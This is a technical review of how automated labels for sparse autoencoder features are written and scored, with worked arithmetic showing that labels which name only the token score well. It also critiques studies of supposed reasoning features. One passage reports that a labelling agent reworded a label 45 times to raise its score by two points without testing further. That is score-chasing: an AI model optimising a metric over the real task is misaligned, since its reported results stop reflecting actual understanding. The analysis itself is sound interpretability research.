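Many of these studies reduce each activation to a yes or no, and the choice of cut-off can reverse the conclusion. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the three invented features look identical, because each fires in the a11, a10 and a01 cells and not in a00. With a cut-off of 2, they can be told apart again. For the token-in-context feature, the interaction calculated from ones and zeros is −1 with the lower cut-off and +1 with the higher one.

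Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. For a GPT-2 neuron, this rule treats a barely positive value the same as a very strong one, which probably raised precision and lowered recall. Karne used the same rule with less risk, because each latent in those SAEs stays at exactly zero until its input passes a learned threshold. In the layer checked, the typical active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% were within 10% of their threshold.

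In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *k* highest-scoring latents on each token, a latent can also turn off because other latents score higher. Suppose the "bank" latent scores 3.0 in both contexts, but the lowest score kept is 2.9 in the money sentence and 3.1 in the paddle sentence. The latent then fires only in the money sentence. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) warns that, because of this competition, small changes in score can alter which latents remain active. Recording scores before the cut-off would show whether the context changed the latent's own score or only the scores of other latents.

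Cut-offs on averages are also unreliable when there are few sentences. Ait Hou and Hwa had about ten for each sense of a word. At that sample size, a latent whose true difference between senses is 0.8 standard deviations would fall below their limit of 0.5 about a quarter of the time and count as sense-blind. A latent with no true difference would exceed the limit about as often.

### How often do labels stop at the token?

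No published study seems to have measured how often labels name the token when the context determines whether the feature fires. The audit of GPT-4's labels counts all kinds of errors together, and the studies of ambiguous words and of sensitivity don't test labels.

The nearest thing to a rate of surface-level labels comes from Karne's study, as a by-product of its search for labels about content. A language model sorted all the labels of latents that had fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. It put 1,413 of Claude Sonnet's 5,238 labels (27%) and 968 of Gemini Flash Lite's 5,211 (19%) in a category for script, formatting and specific tokens. A label that names a word would be suspicious here, because an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share very few words. But the percentages can't be read as error rates, because both sentences have a full stop, and some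 of these latents may really detect full stops or the ends of sentences. The gap between the two explainers suggests that whether a label describes the surface depends partly on which model writes it.

A proper measurement would have to separate two rates. The first is the share of token-identity labels that are wrong, which matters to someone reading such a label. To estimate it, researchers could draw 400 latents with token-identity labels, write 20 natural sentences for each with the token in varied contexts, and count the latents that are inactive on most of the sentences in some contexts but not in others. These 8,000 sentences would give the share to within about five percentage points. The second rate is the share of context-dependent features whose labels name only the token, which measures the explainer's bias. Estimating it would require testing latents regardless of their labels,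 with a larger sample if context-dependent features turned out to be uncommon.

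## Why do standard scores reward labels that name the token?

Readers of a label usually have its score but rarely have counterfactual tests of it. A label that names only the token can score almost as well as the right one, mainly because most excerpts in a standard test don't contain the token and so can't reveal the context the label leaves out.

### How rarely a random excerpt contains the word

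Suppose a latent fires on "so" only in the phrase "so far", and an explainer labels it "the word 'so'". A detection test like that of Paulo and colleagues uses 100 excerpts on which the latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't, each 32 tokens long. A scorer that applies the label literally answers yes whenever an excerpt contains "so". It gets all the activating excerpts right, because each contains "so far", and is wrong only on non-activating excerpts that use "so" differently, as in "so that" or "so tired".

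If "so" makes up 0.2% of tokens, the probability that a random excerpt contains it is

1 − 0.998^32 ≈ 0.062,

and the label's accuracy on the whole test is

½ × (1 + 0.938) ≈ 0.969.

The correct label, "'so' in the phrase 'so far'", would score 100%. A label that leaves out the context scores only three points lower, a difference that a scorer's ordinary mistakes can easily hide. At an accuracy of 85% on 200 excerpts, the standard error is about 2.5 points.

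The label looks much worse on ordinary text. Suppose one "so" in twenty is part of "so far". Ten million tokens would contain about 20,000 uses of "so", and the latent would fire on 1,000 of them. The label is wrong about the other 19,000, so its precision is 5%, although its detection score is 97%.

Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating excerpt above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. For a scorer that only answers yes or no, it is also 0.969.

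If we now replace the random negatives with excerpts that all contain "so" outside "so far", the scorer answers yes to every excerpt when given the label that names only the token. That label scores 50%, which is chance, while the correct label still scores 100%. The latent and its label are the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of negatives.

Fuzzing is even more lenient. The scorer has to tell correct markings from random ones, and a random marking lands on "so" only 0.2% of the time, so the label scores 99.9%. The two scores come apart only when the token is common:

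| Token's share of the text | Random excerpts that contain it | Detection score | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 28% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 97.5% |

Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores because a gap between them can reveal a missing context, especially with common tokens. By the arithmetic above, the gap is about 38 points for a word as common as "the", three points for "so" and almost nothing for a rarer word.

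The gap is also hard to measure for a single feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, and treated anything below 0.5 as poor. When they reworded the labels, the share in the two models was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the share for detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07.

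Average scores were much more stable. Across four corpora, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But van der Ben and colleagues set out to test only stability, and a stable score can still be wrong. For example, the label "the word 'so'" would score about 97% on repeated random draws.

A score can agree with human ratings and still favour labels that name the token. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well the labels of 81 features fitted particular contexts. Fuzzing had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. If the contexts were ones in which the feature fired, as seems likely, the ratings would miss the same faults in a label as the scores do. For example, someone who reads "so far" with "so" marked has no reason to fault the label "the word 'so'".

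### What harder negatives do to the scores

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the way non-activating examples are selected needs to be refined. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, directly compare random non-activating examples with harder ones. For each of eight language models, they trained an SAE and drew 100 active latents at random. Each latent had up to 50 activating examples, 50 random negatives and up to 50 hard negatives. The hard negatives were texts on which the latent did not fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction did. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, alternated as explainer and scorer.

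Averaged over the eight subject models, the AUROC for standard SAEs was:

| Explainer | Scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The score fell in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.16. Chance is 0.5, so hard negatives removed roughly 40% of the first pairing's margin above chance and 30% of the second's, erasing the first pairing's lead.

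The choice of negatives can also change a study's conclusions. Delisle and Tan mainly study a few extremely large activations, which make a single direction dominate the variance an SAE has to reconstruct. They trained a second set of SAEs with that direction removed and compared the labels of the 100 latents that mattered most to each model's predictions. With random negatives, removing the direction raised the scores for GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, whichever model wrote the labels. With Mistral as the explainer, switching to hard negatives changed the improvement from 0.050 to −0.010 for GPT-2 and from 0.113 to −0.004 for Qwen-2.5-7B. With Qwen as the explainer, all five models' scores still improved. Delisle and Tan give error margins only for the random negatives. With Mistral as the explainer, those are about ±0.04 or ±0.05 for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, so the small negative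 values probably mean no change.

We can't read the drop as a measure of surface token bias, because these negatives don't necessarily share the feature's token. The neighbour of a "so far" latent might fire on "so that", which the label "the word 'so'" would wrongly accept. But it might also fire on "thus far", which the label would correctly reject because it doesn't contain "so". Negatives like "thus far" lower the scores of labels that are too broad in meaning, and could even favour a label that only names the token. To test whether a label leaves out context, we need negatives that contain the same token.

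### A predictor that knows only the token

Researchers can also compare a label's score with that of a predictor that has no access to context. Bills and colleagues did this in 2023 with their lookup table of average activations. Atkinson and Feucht describe a comparison, across the layers of GPT-2 XL, between the scores of GPT-4's ordinary labels, the table, and labels that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. Labels of the last kind have to be about tokens, so if an ordinary label scores no better than they do, its score is no evidence that it has captured any context.

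Bills and colleagues credit Dan Mossing, who implemented the baselines, with using the comparison to find many non-trivial neurons, including some for similes. A simile neuron presumably responds to a word such as "like" only when it introduces a simile, so a table with one entry for "like" would predict the neuron's activations badly.

But the comparison works only on text that also uses "so" outside "so far". Suppose the "so far" latent always fires with strength 1. The table then stores 0.05 for "so", since one use in twenty is part of "so far", and zero for everything else. On ordinary text, the table's correlation with the latent's real activation is about √0.05 ≈ 0.22. On excerpts that contain "so far" and no other "so", the correlation is 1. A simulation based on the label "the word 'so'" would score the same on both, because it differs from the table only in scale. So simulation on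 ordinary text can clearly show that the label omits context.

Testing a label on random text takes many excerpts, because this latent fires only once in 10,000 tokens, or about once in every 300 excerpts of 32 tokens. Atkinson and Feucht note that rare firing makes it hard to get a representative sample from random text, which is one reason Bills and colleagues also scored labels on a mixture of top and random excerpts. But with only a few random excerpts per feature, most of a label's mistakes never come up, which helps explain why high-scoring labels did badly in the audit in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

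Bills and colleagues had a more direct score, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's output changes. With D for the average divergence from the model's normal output, it is

1 − E[D(simulated activations)] / E[D(mean activation)],

where the denominator comes from replacing the neuron with its average value. A simulation that fires on every "so" would disturb the model's predictions after "so that". But this too would lower the score only if the test passages contained "so that" or something like it. The method was also expensive, so they mostly used correlation.

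### Good scores from untrained networks

Token detectors can also earn high scores honestly, since they are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined what a high average score says about a network by scoring SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

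- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred

In the control, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can learn to detect it. In the other four versions, each word has a consistent vector.

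Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the labels. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the three randomised versions overlapped with those of the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The smaller the model, the worse the randomised versions did relative to the trained one. By contrast, automatic scores did separate trained from random weights in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

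Token distribution entropy distinguished the versions, although the scores did not. Heap and colleagues calculated it from the excerpts used to write each label. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, meaning that later latents fired on a wider variety of tokens. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, and many latents fired on a single word, such as "papers" or "small". The control had high entropy throughout.

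In a plot of individual latents from the largest model, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores in the randomised versions. The trend was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents, which an average hides, fire on many different tokens, yet a short label still predicts when they fire.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score may reflect simple structure in the text that even random weights preserve. They offer two explanations for why an SAE can find that structure in a random network. The first is that language may already consist of many rarely active features packed into fewer dimensions, which random layers leave largely intact. The second is that the random layers may create or strengthen such a structure. Their experiments with small artificial networks give some support to both explanations,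 and they do not choose between them.

They also note that the experiment covers only one family of models, one text dataset and one default explainer. They add that SAEs on trained models may still find more than SAEs on random ones, and that entropy doesn't directly measure how abstract a feature is.

The random-network experiment is also limited as evidence of surface token bias. If a latent in a random network fires on every "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is a good label and deserves its score. The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is no evidence of features beyond single tokens. We need the base-rate calculation to show that *wrong* labels that name a token score well.

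Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, and this one result does fit that calculation. The SAEs had 64 latents for each dimension of the activations, so larger models had more latents, and Heap and colleagues speculate that more specific latents are easier to classify. A latent for a rarer word would be easier to classify because fewer of the random negatives would contain that word.

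### Scoring a feature without a label

A label's score depends on both the label and the feature, so a low score may reflect a problem with either. Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by leaving out the label. In their intruder detection test, an evaluator has to pick out the intruder from five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four excerpts activate the latent being tested at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. Delimiters mark the tokens where the latent fires in the four real examples and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder.

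Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and averaged 65%, or 78% on the strongest firings. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can stand in for people reasonably well.

This test removes the explainer's errors but not the advantage of token detectors. For the "so far" latent, four excerpts would have "so" marked and the intruder would have an unrelated word marked. An evaluator could find the intruder from the marked words alone. The same would be true for a latent that fires on every "so", which means the test can't distinguish the two latents. The evaluator would need to read the context if the intruder also had "so" marked, in a phrase such as "so that".

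Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes less compute but has the opposite weakness. A small embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and the score depends on whether activating excerpts lie closer to one another than to the rest. The vector mostly reflects the passage as a whole, and the model probably can't interpret the delimiters. The test's scores correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the test underestimates how interpretable latents are, partly because it gives too little weight to the firing token.

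### When careful labels score worse

If a score gives little credit for context, describing the context carefully may not raise a label's score. Parkhamchuk and Payne audited Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released. They examined the first 50 latents of a Gemma 2 2B SAE, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the labels. A good label had to cover most of the latent's firings, be brief, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

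Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven lacked sensitivity, which here includes labels that were too broad or too narrow. Seven described the input when the latent was better explained by what it made the model write next. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too wordy. With a sample of 50, the true failure rate for this SAE is plausibly between about 26% and 52%.

One factually wrong label attributed a latent's firing to the preposition "on", when the latent responded to nouns related to television. The excerpts probably contained phrases such as "on television", and the explainer wrote a surface label that named the wrong word. Most of the failures were of other kinds, and the audit has no separate category for labels that omit context, so 38% does not measure the rate of surface token bias.

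Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared labels for 27 latents from three sources: Delphi, a language-model agent that could run its own tests on a latent before labelling it, and a group of interpretability researchers who could write test prompts and steer the model being studied. The embedding score in the table measures whether a label's vector lies closer to the vectors of activating excerpts than to those of other excerpts.

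| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote the top-scoring label for only one latent. They believe their labels were still the better ones and that the scorer penalised them for including qualifications and edge cases. The labels may also have been poor classifiers, even if they were true.

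A real "so far" latent is the clearest case. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. Unlike the invented label above, Delphi's label includes the necessary context. The human label scored 59%. According to that label, the latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

The content of the human label can't explain that result. If half the test excerpts were activating and the scorer applied Delphi's label literally, a score of 97.5% means that at most 5% of the activating excerpts lacked "so far". The human label also covers "so far", and random negatives would hardly ever contain "thus far" or "to date", so applied literally it should have scored about as well as Delphi's. The scorer must have misapplied it, perhaps by counting "to" on its own as a match. If "to" is 2.5% of tokens, it appears in more than half of random 32-token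 excerpts, but that would lower the score only to about 72%, so something else must have gone wrong as well.

In other cases, a low score does reflect a problem with the label. The human label for another latent described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A label that is merely hard to apply should score around 50%. These much lower scores mean that the scorer tended to choose the wrong excerpts, so the label gave a misleading idea of the latent. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate in manual testing, but it is of little use to others if only its author can apply it correctly.

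The researchers labeled a third latent as predicting a next token related to applications. Their label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. A label that correctly describes what the model will write next may not help a scorer much in picking out the texts on which the latent fires.

We can't tell from the averages how much each of these problems contributed. The near tie on embedding scores suggests that the human labels were about the right subjects, and that they fell behind when a language model had to apply their conditions. But embedding scores are too coarse to show whether the conditions were right. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's figures, Delphi led the researchers by 19.5 points on the five latents with the highest token concentration, where a short label should have been enough, and by 16.7 on the five with the lowest. These figures don't support their claim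 that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse, which would fit the idea that complicated features need qualifications that the scorer can't handle.

Having people apply both sets of labels to the same excerpts, or using a stronger scorer, would separate the two explanations better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower scores.

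Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may also have a ceiling, because no short description fits some latents. They call the evidence for this weak. The low human scores add little to it, because labels can score badly with or without a ceiling. The near tie between Delphi and the agent is more relevant, but the same model wrote both sets of labels, and Parkhamchuk and Payne had tuned the agent against the same scores.

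As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, because labels of that kind scored best. On one latent, the agent reworded its label 45 times, trying to gain two points, without running any further tests. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring label will often keep the one that names only the token, because adding context does little to improve the score. With random negatives, correcting the label "the word 'so'" to include "far" would raise the score by about three points, whereas the longer wording of the real "so far" label lowered it by nearly forty.

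## When does the explainer make the opposite error?

An explainer that avoids naming tokens can make the opposite error. On Neuronpedia, GPT-5 labelled one latent in Llama 3.1 8B 'third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s."' *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this label with a sentence about an analyst who checks some figures, signs a report and sends it on. The latent fired on none of the three verbs, but it fired on a list of invented film titles such as "The Dog Hates Mondays", at about four times the highest strength Neuronpedia had recorded.

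"Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's label may well have fitted every excerpt it received. But the label also covers thousands of other verbs. He and colleagues label the latent as film titles containing the word "Hates", which could be too narrow. They show only one test sentence per label, and the one for their own label uses "Hates" three times, always in a film title. A sentence such as "She hates Mondays" would help show whether the latent activates on the word in general or only in film titles.

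### Labels broader than the feature

*SAEExplainer* also describes a case tested on more sentences, in which a latent in Gemma 2 9B responds to the HTML tags for superscript text. An early version of the researchers' explainer labelled it "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the ten sentences written from that label made the latent reach half its recorded maximum activation. The next version's label specified the opening tag for a table footnote, which was more specific but no more accurate, and all ten sentences failed again. When the label named the superscript tags, all ten succeeded.

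Over-abstraction also makes unrelated features look alike. He et al. compared 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and selected the tenth of pairs with the least similar directions. For 15.9% of these pairs, the default Neuronpedia labels ranked in the most similar tenth of all label pairs. If labels had nothing to do with directions, we would expect 10%. One such pair was labeled "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". With labels written by Claude, the figure fell to 6.7%. Some of the pairs may deserve similar labels, because the least similar directions include opposite ones, which can concern the same subject.

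Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, likewise conclude that automatic labels "tend to be overly broad". But that description fits both errors, because a label that names only the token is also too broad for a feature that depends on context.

The unmarked words in an excerpt normally help an explainer avoid over-abstraction. But a film title seldom has a second verb, so an explainer given excerpts full of titles would see few unmarked verbs.

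Unmarked words are also little help when the label names something that no single word expresses. Suppose a latent fires on "wait" in passages where a model abandons one approach for another. The label "backtracking" doesn't specify which word in the passage the latent should fire on, so the unmarked words don't contradict it. This makes labels for kinds of reasoning especially hard to check against activating excerpts.

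### Choosing candidate reasoning features

Many researchers look for reasoning features by comparing activations on text with and without written-out reasoning, and they interpret the features that differ most as representing reasoning. Some also test what the features do. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) amplified the features they found, which raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) calls one feature "Reasoning Monitor" and reports that suppressing important features badly impaired the model's formal mathematical output.

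These experiments show that the features affect what a model writes, but a feature for the word "wait" could do that too. Amplifying it might make the model write "wait" more often, which might lead it to try the problem again. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) finds that reasoning-related features fire alongside much the same words in different model families, which is what we would expect whether the features detect the words or the reasoning.

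Ma, Liang and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It fires reliably on reasoning in many subjects and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

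They drew reasoning text from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary text from the Pile, a large English corpus. They used 1,000 texts from each source, cut to 64 tokens. For each feature, they recorded the strongest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of their typical spread:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation.

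The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection.

Cutting the texts to 64 tokens probably affected which features were found. In the first 64 tokens of a written solution, phrases such as "First, I need to" are common and little of the problem has usually been solved. A feature for checking a result or abandoning an approach would have had few chances to fire.

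The candidates also depended heavily on the collection. Across the six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, the lists from mathematics and general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features. A feature for general reasoning should appear on both lists, so most candidates must respond to something more specific, such as a subject or a style of writing.

### Adding a few words to ordinary text

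For each candidate feature, Ma, Liang and colleagues ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation on them, then inserted a few of the top tokens into each of 500 ordinary texts of 64 tokens. They tried eight arrangements, including three tokens at the start, three tokens scattered through the text, and two-word or three-word sequences at random positions. They argued that inserting a few such tokens should not raise a feature's activation much if the feature detected reasoning.

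They compared the texts with and without the insertions, again using Cohen's d, and classified each feature by the largest effect that any arrangement had. The last column of the table gives the probability, at the lower limit of each class, that a random text with the insertion activates the feature more strongly than one without it. The conversion from Cohen's d assumes bell-shaped distributions, so these probabilities are only a rough guide.

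| Class | Effect size | Probability at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | – |

In the study's 14 main configurations, which use Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek reasoning model, 45% to 90% of candidates fall in the first three classes. Including the other eight configurations, which add older models and other ways of ranking features, widens the range to between 43% and 96%.

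The share in the strongest class was much lower, between 23% and 66% in the main configurations. In the two Gemma 2 models, it was between 1% and 8%. In the smaller Gemma 2 model with general questions, 43 of the 100 candidates counted as responding to tokens, but 35 of them were in the weak class and only one was in the strongest.

Random variation can explain only a few of the weak responses. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature with no real response would reach a d of 0.2 in the best of eight arrangements less than 1% of the time. But choosing the best arrangement exaggerates small effects. A feature with a true effect of 0.1 in every arrangement could reach the weak class up to 37% of the time.

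A weak response to inserted words also leaves most of a feature's behaviour unexplained. In the Gemma 2 models, candidate features differed between reasoning and ordinary text by an average d of 0.60 to 0.76, but the best insertions produced only 0.21 to 0.29, less than half the difference used to select them. In most Gemma 3 configurations, the insertions had an average effect of at least 0.7, and sometimes above 1.4, so the words explain much more there.

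The researchers also report that, in one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised activations to the level of real reasoning text. The mean did rise from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. The mean probably reflects a few features with very high activations.

In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the start of the text was the most effective arrangement for about 70% of the features. The study describes no control that inserted unrelated words, such as "table" or "green", in the same place. That control would have shown how much of the response came from the original tokens and how much from disturbing the text.

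The inserted words can also carry meaning. "I need to" at the start of an ordinary paragraph suggests that a plan will follow, so a feature for planning might reasonably respond to it. Insertion also covers only part of the two-by-two test, the words without the reasoning. A feature that fires on "wait" in ordinary text might also fire on backtracking that doesn't contain the word. The researchers did not report testing for this in the features that responded to insertions, so the results show that words help activate these features, but not that the features detect only words.

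Token concentration cannot replace the insertion test. Of the main configurations, Gemma 3 12B at layer 27, with general questions, had the highest average concentration. On average, the 30 tokens that most strongly activated a feature accounted for 71% of its activation, but insertions had an average effect of only 0.70. Gemma 3 4B at layer 17, with mathematics, had the lowest concentration, 40%, but a larger effect, 1.40.

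### Counterexamples for the remaining features

The features that did not respond to insertions were better candidates for real reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues sampled up to 20 from each configuration and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. Gemini used each feature's top tokens and activating excerpts to propose what the feature detected. It then wrote five texts with that pattern but no reasoning, and five with reasoning but not the pattern.

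A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A reasoning text counted if it activated the feature at less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini revised its proposal until it had three counterexamples of each kind or reached ten rounds.

None of the 248 features sampled from the main configurations qualified as genuine, nor did any of the 126 from the other eight configurations. Some of the texts were very effective. One feature fired on "I" in openings such as "First, I need to identify the core mathematical operation", and just as strongly on "I" in "First, I need to wipe the table."

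The procedure is strict enough to fail a fairly good feature. Over ten rounds, a feature that was right on nine in ten texts of each kind would face 50 of each, and would make at least three mistakes of each kind about 79% of the time. But most features failed much sooner. Of the 153 features for which the study gives the number of rounds, three quarters needed only one or two, which means at most ten texts of each kind. A feature that was right nine times in ten would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time. So most of these features must often be wrong on such texts, although Gemini wrote the texts to make them fail, and they may be wrong less often on ordinary text.

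The researchers published counterexamples for 20 features from one configuration, and some are questionable. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning begins with someone working out whether their car tyres are properly inflated and deciding to check the recommended pressure on the door. The study's own definition of reasoning includes "deliberative planning", and this text seems to qualify. Another text, which supposedly does contain reasoning, just states that the ethical risks of AI development are greatest during data collection. A feature that detects reasoning should activate on the first text but not the second.

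The study also has no positive control. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text, would show how often an accurate interpretation passes. Without that comparison, zero out of 248 is good evidence that these features aren't simply reasoning detectors, but it doesn't show that they have nothing to do with reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. They did not search exhaustively for counterexamples, and their definition could exclude features that take part in reasoning indirectly. A feature might respond to both a cue word and some aspect of the reasoning, or many features might together represent reasoning that none of them represents alone. Their results also cover only certain models and kinds of SAE.

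The researchers put little weight on their steering test, which amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B. None of the three improved the model's scores on hard mathematics or science questions. One lowered its accuracy on the science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model's writing in general.

### Why an SAE might learn the cue

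The researchers also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the cue words and miss the reasoning. They assume that a cue such as "wait" always adds the same direction to the activation, whereas the rest of the reasoning varies from case to case. In their model, the activation is

h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and *a* its strength. The vector *g* is random and spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1, so *b* sets the size of the varied part.

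An SAE that charges a penalty λ for each unit of activation keeps the cue at strength max(*a* − λ/2, 0), the same shrinkage as in the argument about spurious localization. For the varied part, the theorem limits the expected sum of the squared activations to

b² × 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b),

where φ is the standard bell curve. The limit falls very quickly as the number of directions grows.

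If *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps three quarters of its strength. If the varied part spreads over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.1, below the 0.25 needed to activate a latent. Here *u* is 2.5, and the SAE captures at most 1.4% of the varied part, although that part is as large as the cue.

A second theorem covers SAEs that keep only the K strongest latents. The share of the varied part that they capture is at most

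K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2).

With 20 active latents and 1,000 directions, this is about 34%.

Both results assume that reasoning has no stable direction. If every case of backtracking added the same direction to the activation, with or without the word "wait", an SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorems show what would happen if reasoning were spread out, but they don't establish that it is. They also assume that the SAE already has a latent for every direction, and the researchers say the theorems do not fully describe training.

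There is some evidence that at least one kind of reasoning has a stable direction. The chunk-level latent that Wang and colleagues chose for backtracking detected 66% of passages without the cue words. That SAE learned from averages over whole passages, so a direction too weak to activate a latent at any single token may have been detectable in those averages.

### From researchers' interpretations to automatic labels

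Ma, Liang and colleagues tested an interpretation that researchers base on how the features were selected. They did not have an explainer label the features in the usual way or check their existing labels. An ordinary pipeline might have correctly labelled many of the features as detecting phrases such as "First, I need to". The 248 failures therefore don't measure how often automatic labels are too abstract.

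The same problem with the evidence applies to the opposite error. When every excerpt comes from written-out reasoning, the labels "wait" and "backtracking" fit equally well, so the choice depends on whether the explainer prefers literal or abstract labels. A prompt that pushes explainers toward abstract labels will therefore correct some errors and cause others.

Gemini's revised interpretations show what a better label might look like. At least six of the 20 published combine a particular word, punctuation mark or small class of words with a condition on the surrounding text. Examples include "I" in statements of a plan, and "to" when it expresses purpose or necessity. "Reasoning" is too abstract a label for these features, but "the word 'I'" would also be wrong if the feature activates on "I" only after "First".

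These interpretations can also contain errors. One describes a feature that fires on a comma between an introductory phrase and the words "I need to". The model has not yet processed "I need to" when it reaches the comma, so those words can't affect whether the feature fires there. Gemini had tested its proposals against new texts, but texts that always contain the whole pattern can't show which part of it matters.

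## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Researchers have proposed remedies for nearly every stage of labelling, from choosing excerpts to training the explainer. Most of them raise labels' general scores. Nobody seems to have tested them directly on token-identity labels for context-dependent features, so we have to judge from how each remedy works whether its gains are likely to carry over. A remedy should help most if it supplies examples where the token appears but the feature does not fire, since activating excerpts leave these out.

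### Different excerpts

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from three samples of excerpts: only the strongest firings, a random draw from all firings, and an equal number from each tenth of the activation range. Across more than 500 latents, the two broader samples gave very similar scores, and both scored better than the strongest firings alone. Labels written from the strongest firings were better at rejecting non-activating text but missed more of the weaker firings.

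For individual latents, the choice can make a large difference in either direction. The table gives scores and shortened labels for the buffer latent mentioned earlier and for one that responds to food.

| Latent | Excerpts | Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest | The concept of a buffer that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Buffers, zones or cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
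| Food | Strongest | Food, often leftovers, and eating, serving or storing it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

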